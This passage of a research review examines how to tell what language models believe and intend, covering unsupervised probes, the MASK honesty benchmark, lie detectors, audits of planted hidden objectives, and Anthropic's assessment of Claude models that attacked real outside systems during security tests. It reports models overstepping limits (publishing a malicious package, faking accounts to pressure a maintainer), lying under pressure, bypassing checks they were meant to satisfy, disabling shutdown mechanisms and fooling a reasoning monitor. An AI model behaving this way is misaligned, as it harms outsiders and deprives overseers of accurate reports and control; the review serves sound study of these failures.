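They then designed a task that ICM could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model doesn't associate good poems with the sun. Consistency can bring out a concept that the model already associates with the task, but not an unrelated one that someone else has in mind.

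### Where the right answers come from

A replication suggests that much of the gain comes from making the task clear to the model. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a model given no examples and a model given many correctly labeled examples. Feeding a model's own answers back to it as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

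They also found that the result on misconceptions depended partly on the answer key, because the rule against contradictions grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true or false. Asked for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the model had to give London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. If it recognised that one of these was wrong, it got the other three right without having to judge them separately. The maths and blog results don't depend on this rule.

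*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how a method without labels can work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set. In its example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent divide equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard (35 percent) is more popular than mayonnaise (30 percent) on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, but the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both.

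Maximising coherence therefore finds the answers that best fit the picture the model learned in training. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when this picture is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They warn that the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate in practice. The theorem also assumes that some correct answers are available.

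One of their experiments supports the idea that coherence carries information about truth. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deceptive ones, designed to be wrong but convincing. A very small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution on its own. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence favoured the honest solutions.

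Pushing coherence too far can lower accuracy. In another of their experiments, a small model revised its answers to 100 maths problems over 40 rounds. Its accuracy began at 24.9 percent and ended at 35.6, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a larger drop when they ran the original ICM code on the task of picking the better reply. The labels reached about 75 percent accuracy and then fell to about 46. One needs correct answers to find the peak and stop there.

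### What the probes lack

If a logical inductor's deductive process never listed any theorems, its prices would still settle on coherent values, but there would be no theorems to guide them towards the truth. CCS is in much the same position. In both cases, consistency rules out most assignments of probabilities but leaves many that differ on everything of interest.

The exchange that Farquhar and colleagues use also resembles the swap that earlier gave two logical inductors different limits. That swap needed a symbol that appeared in no listed theorem, but in CCS one can exchange the answers to any question, because each term in the loss depends on only one question.

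ICM does compare them. Its rules against contradiction resemble a short list of proved links between sentences. The model's training also resembles a deductive process in one respect, because each prediction of the next word was settled when that word appeared. But the word was whatever somebody had written, so training rewards a model for knowing that people say the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Knowing that the claim is false is rewarded only to the extent that this fact affects what people write.

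Stricter logical requirements would exclude some candidates but would not leave truth as the only one. Requiring the probe to handle "and" correctly, for instance, would exclude the probe that is wrong about everything, but a consistent set of false opinions also obeys every law of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups will write. Each set of beliefs is another candidate.

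Levinstein and Herrmann similarly point out that a probe could track "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". But for an unpopular truth, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that applied this rule to both would give each a zero and incur a large penalty. To avoid this penalty, it would have to treat negated sentences differently. A probe that tracked only "commonly believed" would avoid it more easily, as long as the public has a definite opinion on every question.

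Burns suggested in 2022 that the candidates might be few enough to list and check. If there were only eight, three well-chosen questions with known answers could identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the number is small. A worse problem is that some candidates may agree on every question anyone can check, in which case no number of such questions will separate them.

### From questions with answers to questions without

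CCS uses no answers in training, but the experimenters later compared its predictions with an answer key to get the 71.2 percent figure. These methods, however, are meant to answer questions that have no key.

A probe's accuracy on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions, because the scored questions are ones somebody was able to check, not a random sample. If they were drawn at random from a large collection, a probe that was right on 90 percent of 1,000 questions would very likely be right on 88 to 92 percent of the whole collection. Levinstein and Herrmann list features that would coincide with truth on questions with known answers, including "true and can be easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that followed the textbooks would score as well as one that followed the truth, except on questions where the textbooks were wrong.

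Evidence that a probe keeps working when the questions change in the relevant way could support the step. The blog experiment is the best example because it scored answers that human judges could not have supplied. However, it covers only one task, and text by men and women contains patterns that a model is likely to learn.

Other changes have broken methods that looked reliable. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with correct labels on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. The probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on scientific facts, a subject they hadn't seen. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent. *Did you lie* reports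 a similar drop for lie detectors. Those that read a model's activations or word probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) systematically tried to reproduce the conditions of real use. They took the school maths problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

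Another experiment used statements about politics that had unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, the results of nearly all the methods matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The one exception, which combined the votes of many probes, did less well on other tests.

Another task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on unlabelled examples that were all, or almost all, safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that relied on these examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the same approach scored 0.67 on a model with 8 billion. It was only possible to tell that the approach had failed on the smaller model by checking its results against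 labels on the commands.

Canavan and colleagues point out that, in real use, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The methods' confidence gives little warning of it. When the researchers mixed maths claims with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their political answers as to their maths answers. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the researchers' summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

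Even a perfect score on an answer key would not quite establish what a model believes, because the key records facts about the world, not the model's beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that read this belief correctly would be marked wrong, and one that gave "Canberra" would be marked right.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the second kind of probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or buy shares based on them. On this view, a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce its answers. Researchers can test this without an answer key by altering the pattern and checking whether the answers change. But a model that answers as Alice would is also using a pattern,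 and altering that pattern could change its answers just as much.

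## Testing whether a model is honest

A shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater is safe to leave on overnight. A laboratory can settle whether that is true by running the heater all night. Whether the chatbot's underlying model believes the statement is a separate question, because it may have read fault reports that contradict it. Even if the model believes the heater is safe, it may have said so for another reason. If the shop instructed it to call every product safe, it would have said the same about a heater it believed to be dangerous.

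An answer is honest if the model gives it because it believes the answer is true. Calling an answer honest is therefore partly a claim about what the model would have said if it had believed something else, which, like the payoff from an untaken action, never happened. One could test for honesty by showing the model a new fault report and asking again, but the test works only if the report changes the model's belief and nothing else. An observer can often settle whether a statement is true, but has to use other evidence to infer what the model believes and why it made the statement.

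### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure only how much a model knows. A model that has learned more facts scores higher on such a test even if it lies just as readily. Their test compares what a model says with what it believes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief but that the speaker wants someone to accept as true.

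Each example concerns a fact that people can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4). To find the model's belief, the researchers ask it the question three times without giving it a reason to lie. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. If all the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to answer differently, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine.

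A second language model then reads each reply and records which answer the reply commits to, and a program compares that answer with the tested model's belief. The reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief and as honest if it matches. If the tested model dodges the question under pressure, or has no stable belief, the example counts as neither. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. The procedure does not check whether the model intends to mislead, which the pressure prompts are meant to guarantee.

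The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neutral answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

The headline honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies. The smallest Llama model therefore gets the best score, 86.9 percent, although it answered only about one example in seven honestly. In most examples, it had no stable belief to contradict or didn't commit to an answer.

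This affects the best-known result, that models trained with more computing power scored lower on honesty. Across 27 models, computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with correct answers to neutral prompts and −0.60 with the honesty score. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also used a stricter measure, which repeats each pressure prompt ten times and counts a single lie as failure. The evidence that scale failed to make these models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less honest.

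Scores have since risen a lot. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72 percent for honesty and the top models score about 96. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, lists 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores still include examples that count as neither honest nor dishonest, which Scale Labs estimates are 25 to 35 percent of the total, depending on the model. A model that scores 96 might therefore have told the truth in only two-thirds of cases.

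The improvement hasn't been uniform. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models, most of which fall on or below the old downward trend. Two are far more honest than the trend predicts, and are also among the most accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

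### A model that misreports both times

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. Suppose a model believes that a certain heater is dangerous. It could answer in four ways.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK result | Answers that contradict the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Honest | Neither |
| Dangerous | Safe | Lie | The one under pressure |
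| Safe | Safe | Honest | Both |
| Safe | Dangerous | Lie | The neutral one |

A model that always says "safe" gets a better honesty score than one that says so only under pressure. In the last row, the test marks the model as lying when it says what it believes.

Repeating the question doesn't help, because a model can keep giving the same false answer. The related questions make a false story harder to maintain, but they only check that the answers are consistent. The probes in the last section had the same weakness. The accuracy score helps somewhat, since "safe" is the wrong answer to the neutral question. But an honest model with a mistaken belief would give the same answer, and there is no accuracy score if nobody knows whether the heater is safe.

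Ren and colleagues have evidence that neutral answers indicated what the models they tested believed. After GPT-4o replied, they asked it whether it had told the truth, using a question designed to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the MASK labels in 83.6 percent of cases. But a model that kept up a pretence throughout would also pass this check.

Some models give false answers to plain questions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines Chinese models that withhold or deny certain facts. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 14.8 percent of the relevant facts, and 37.6 percent of its replies contained lies. When the prompt began with a few worked examples, it mentioned 74.4 percent of the facts and lied in 13.1 percent of its replies. The model therefore had most of the facts, but ordinary questioning mostly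 didn't bring them out.

Developers also train against the behaviour that MASK measures. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company has a language model judge replies during training and lowers the reward for deceptive ones. It then measures deception with a modified version of MASK. The score would rise whether this training made the model more honest or only taught it to give the same answer in both settings.

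According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50 percent dishonesty on MASK for releasing a model. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI justified the release by saying that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

A detector that reads a model's activations might catch a lie that the model never admits to. But to train and test such a detector, researchers need examples that they know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

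Much misleading behaviour isn't strategic. A stick insect fools birds without trying to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea what its owner thinks. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the other players believe, and would stop if they seemed certain to call. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, one has to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were part of a plan to mislead.

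Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. It knows of a possible breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were safe. This is a lie under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction. When they asked the same model to guess the most likely job of a prompt's writer, it very often named an AI researcher or engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real users. They admit that the question itself may draw attention to how artificial a prompt is.

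A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Asking Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it give its real identity again after most MASK prompts and after "Pretend you are Qwen", but usually not after "You are Qwen". If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so. Anyone who compared its answer with what it says in other conversations would still label it a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels replies this way, counting a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

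Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems.

| Workaround | Why it might help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce | One still has to know what the model believes, and how to count fiction |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is seldom ambiguous | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
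| Train a belief or a habit of lying into a model | The researchers choose what it should believe | They must check that it took on the belief, which is harder if it also learned to hide it |
| Study models doing real tasks | Their actions may contradict their words | There are more possible explanations for each action |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody has the strategic examples needed to test it |

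They think all five are worth pursuing but expect them to fall short. Their explanation starts with how people attribute beliefs to animals. If a dog wants food and goes to the kitchen, it presumably believes food is there. This inference relies on knowing what dogs want. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are in doubt, and in a conversation its only actions are statements. An agent that edits files or runs programs provides more evidence, since a log of its actions may contradict its account of them.

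Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it makes its behaviour predictable. On this view, there may be no precise fact about what a system believes. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This vagueness seldom matters for people, because their beliefs stay fairly stable between conversations. But a model's beliefs can change with the prompt, so the vagueness extends well beyond small details.

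### Detecting lies in models trained to tell them

The British government's AI Security Institute has made the most careful attempt to create lies in which the model's actual belief is known. Its researchers first looked at seven existing families of models trained to keep secrets. *Did you lie* reports little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to say the sky is green, for example, may be repeating a phrase rather than lying.

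They then trained 13 models of their own. One kind believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", and its written reasoning gives the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly what the user's gender is, it replies that it has no information. On new tasks like the translation, the better of the two underlying models acted on the hidden belief 78 percent of the time. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English.

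The institute tested several detectors on these models and, for comparison, on models prompted to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompt told the model to lie | Training taught it to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads them as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
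| Classifier that uses its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Given one lie and one honest reply, each of the two probes would still score the lie higher about 75 percent of the time. But their cutoffs, set using ordinary replies, no longer separated lies from honest replies well. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when a prompt gave the model the same secret about gender, so its decline on the trained models probably came from the training. The other two detectors did badly in both cases, which suggests that they had never learned to recognise this sort of lie.

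A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. That figure overstates how well it works, because the researchers had kept only replies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They point out that some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, because showing that a model is lying requires first showing what it believes, which already requires a way to detect the lie. A test set built this way contains only lies that somebody can detect in some setting. The researchers conclude that present detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, though they may be useful alongside other checks.

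Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and had people review them. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when true and false replies came from the same character, so that the prompt could not be used to tell them apart. Some of the success of earlier probes may therefore have come from detecting differences between prompts.

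### The honest reporter and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that even a perfect record of what people conclude in every case they can check might not be enough to train a model to report what it knows. Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people.

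Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, a predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

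Two very different reporters could result. One, called the direct translator, is honest and puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer from people | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
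| A thief carries the diamond out | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photo | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds a false picture into the cable | Diamond | Yes, but wrong | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first three cases, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same loss. Adding the last case makes the problem worse, because people would label it "yes" and training would penalise the honest reporter for its correct answer.

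Someone who later opened the vault could correct the label, just as a late proof corrects a price in a logical inductor. But if nobody ever discovers the tampering, the label stays wrong and the human simulator is never penalized for its mistake.

It isn't obvious whether training would produce the honest reporter or the human simulator. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so translating the result, as the honest reporter does, may be the easiest way to answer. But people supplied the labels, which favours the human simulator because it reproduces even their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training is likely to produce the human simulator.

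The first approach is to look for better training data. A trusted person could tamper with the camera and then label the result, knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the tamperer uses one of them. An ordinary observer would probably miss it, so a reporter that imitated that observer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitated an exceptionally careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, would answer correctly. That reporter would still miss an attack that used a property of transistors no human understands, even if the predictor understood it.

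AI assistants could teach people more so that they could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than assistants can turn it into explanations, which would leave some attacks beyond human understanding. More radically, people could adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the video. But that picture might describe the vault without anything that corresponds to a diamond, and people who used it would no longer know how to answer the original question.

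## What a model intended

An agent intends a result if it acts in order to bring that result about. If one person sends money to the wrong account to steal it and another does so because of a misspelt name, the bank's records of the two payments may look the same. AI models that run programs and send messages leave the same kind of record. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the worst misbehaviour.

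What a model intended affects what a developer should do next. A model that deletes a program monitoring it may only have wanted to make the system faster. In that case, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

### Looking for an aim that somebody planted

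One way to study intentions is to give a model an aim and see whether other people can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second system that scores replies in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this.

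The model also began to exploit the other five errors, although no training had rewarded this. It would not have done so if it had learned only 47 separate habits. More likely, it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it thought reward models would score highly.

Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. A team succeeded if it described the aim correctly, which the organisers could check because they had given the model that aim.

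That was a single model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from made-up reports that evaluators had observed it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

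The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After a long investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor could always use ordinary chat, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
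| Chat and records of an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Chat and replies steered towards honesty by altering the model's activations | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The auditor could also fail when it had good evidence. Some models faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, and a tool that reads activations pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

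Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from reports and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time with the hardest group, which had the same 14 behaviours but had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

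### A record without an answer key

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but this was untrue because of a configuration error. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

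Anthropic changed its view of what the models had been thinking. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to motivated reasoning as well as poor security. The September assessment withdrew the July claim because that claim had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

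The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Throughout its written reasoning, the model described the environment as a simulation. At one point it wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so for 1 percent and had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation. We would expect some of this gap even if the model had read the evidence without bias, because it had been told there was no internet access and the copies hadn't seen that instruction.

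A second test is harder to explain in that way. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged that possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note, 27 percent of the time compared with 13 percent otherwise.

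The researchers then edited the records and let the models continue from that point.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the same route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-standing business | 67% |
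| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The technical signs led Mythos 5 to mention in 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, that the target might be real, but it acted as before.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different excuse. It wrote that its target was a real website but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none.

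Anthropic also examined the models' activations with a tool that describes them in sentences. At 234 steps, Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, but at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats the mismatch as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

The assessment concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that their conduct was reckless. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and carried on even when the signs that it was real were hard to ignore. But Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence of what the models had done. It also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that it was reasoning misleadingly.

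These findings cover only the four incidents. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code (AISI, 2026). The model was trying to deceive an outsider, but this doesn't show that it was hiding anything from its testers.

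### Mistake, indifference or determination to finish

The record of Mythos 5 allows at least three readings. The model may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It may not have cared whether they were real. Or it may have cared about outsiders, but less than about finishing its task, and rationalized what it did.

In further experiments, researchers could distinguish between these readings by first convincing the model that a certain action would harm real people, and then varying the alternatives.

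| Alternative to the harmful action | If it had been mistaken | If it is indifferent | If it puts the task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except giving up | Gives up | Goes ahead | Often goes ahead |
| An equally quick harmless route | Takes it | Takes either | Takes it |
| A much slower harmless route | Takes it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if the delay is long enough |

Anthropic's replays partly cover the first row. When told plainly that the host was real, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, which counts against complete indifference. But in 22 percent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A mistake can't be the whole explanation either, because the model wrote that the target might be real after seeing the technical signs, yet didn't stop.

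Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 was strongly inclined to continue the task. When a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task was the last thing it read, it stopped 90 percent of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40 percent of the time. The third reading therefore fits Mythos 5 best. A mistake about permission explains more of what Opus 4.7 did, since that model responded to notices about access and not to evidence that the company was real.

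*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated versions of the British incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is also evidence that the attack in the British incident was not a simple mistake. But the belief a model states when asked may not be the one that guides its actions.

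Restraint can be as hard to interpret as harm. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, broke into another organisation's system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed the record from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of cases, so it is hard to tell whether it first stopped out of concern for outsiders.

In other replays, the model had a way to end its task without penalty if the test environment had failed. After its target went offline, it gave up every time within four turns. This is evidence that attacking outsiders was not a goal in itself, but it doesn't help us choose between the three readings, because in all three the attack was a means of finishing the task.

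The model may have had no view about outsiders and been following a habit. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated, which was true during training. It may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. However, in the tasks where it did this most, the behaviour became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

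Safe experiments can't quite recreate the original situation. In Anthropic's simulated version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, and each time it had correctly written that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. To find out what it would do to people it believed were real, researchers would have to put real people at risk or deceive the model completely.

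### The lesson of the signing apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

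Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see similar faults in research on scheming, which means pursuing unwanted aims covertly and strategically. They object first to the reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.

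Summerfield and colleagues also object to weak controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, when they could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating dramatic experiments with a harmless story. If a model hesitates between two conflicting instructions about desserts just as it does between finishing its work and shutting down, its hesitation is not evidence of a wish to survive.

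The 2026 assessment avoids some of these faults. Nobody designed the incidents to provoke the behaviour, and the edited replays have controls. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which gives some indication of how rare such cases are. Relying on a model's own words remains a problem. When an automatic monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the talk of simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

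*If we had a misalignment warning shot* agrees that alarming behaviour often has an innocent explanation, and lists ten examples. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority. But it argues that several weak pieces of evidence can together support a claim about motive, as long as they aren't all open to the same error.

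Its main example is a model called Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check to some software. The check then blocked the model's own work because the software already contained many errors. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was lazy. It never advised other people to leave the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had honestly thought they should stay.

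The researchers also tested whether the model would try to hide the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of intent to deceive. They warned that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

By the same standard, the evidence about Mythos 5 is less varied than it looks. Its written reasoning and its answers to questions both depend on the model's self-reports. The tool that reads activations is not fully independent of them. When it describes the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may only be describing the argument the model is writing. The edited replays don't depend on self-reports, but they are better evidence that the model kept going despite signs of danger than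 that it secretly knew the systems were real.

### A state inside the model or a pattern in what it does

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is. On a realist view such as Jerry Fodor's, it is a state inside an agent that represents a goal and helps cause the agent's actions. Two agents could then behave identically but have different intentions. Investigators would have to find the state and show that it helps cause the agent's actions.

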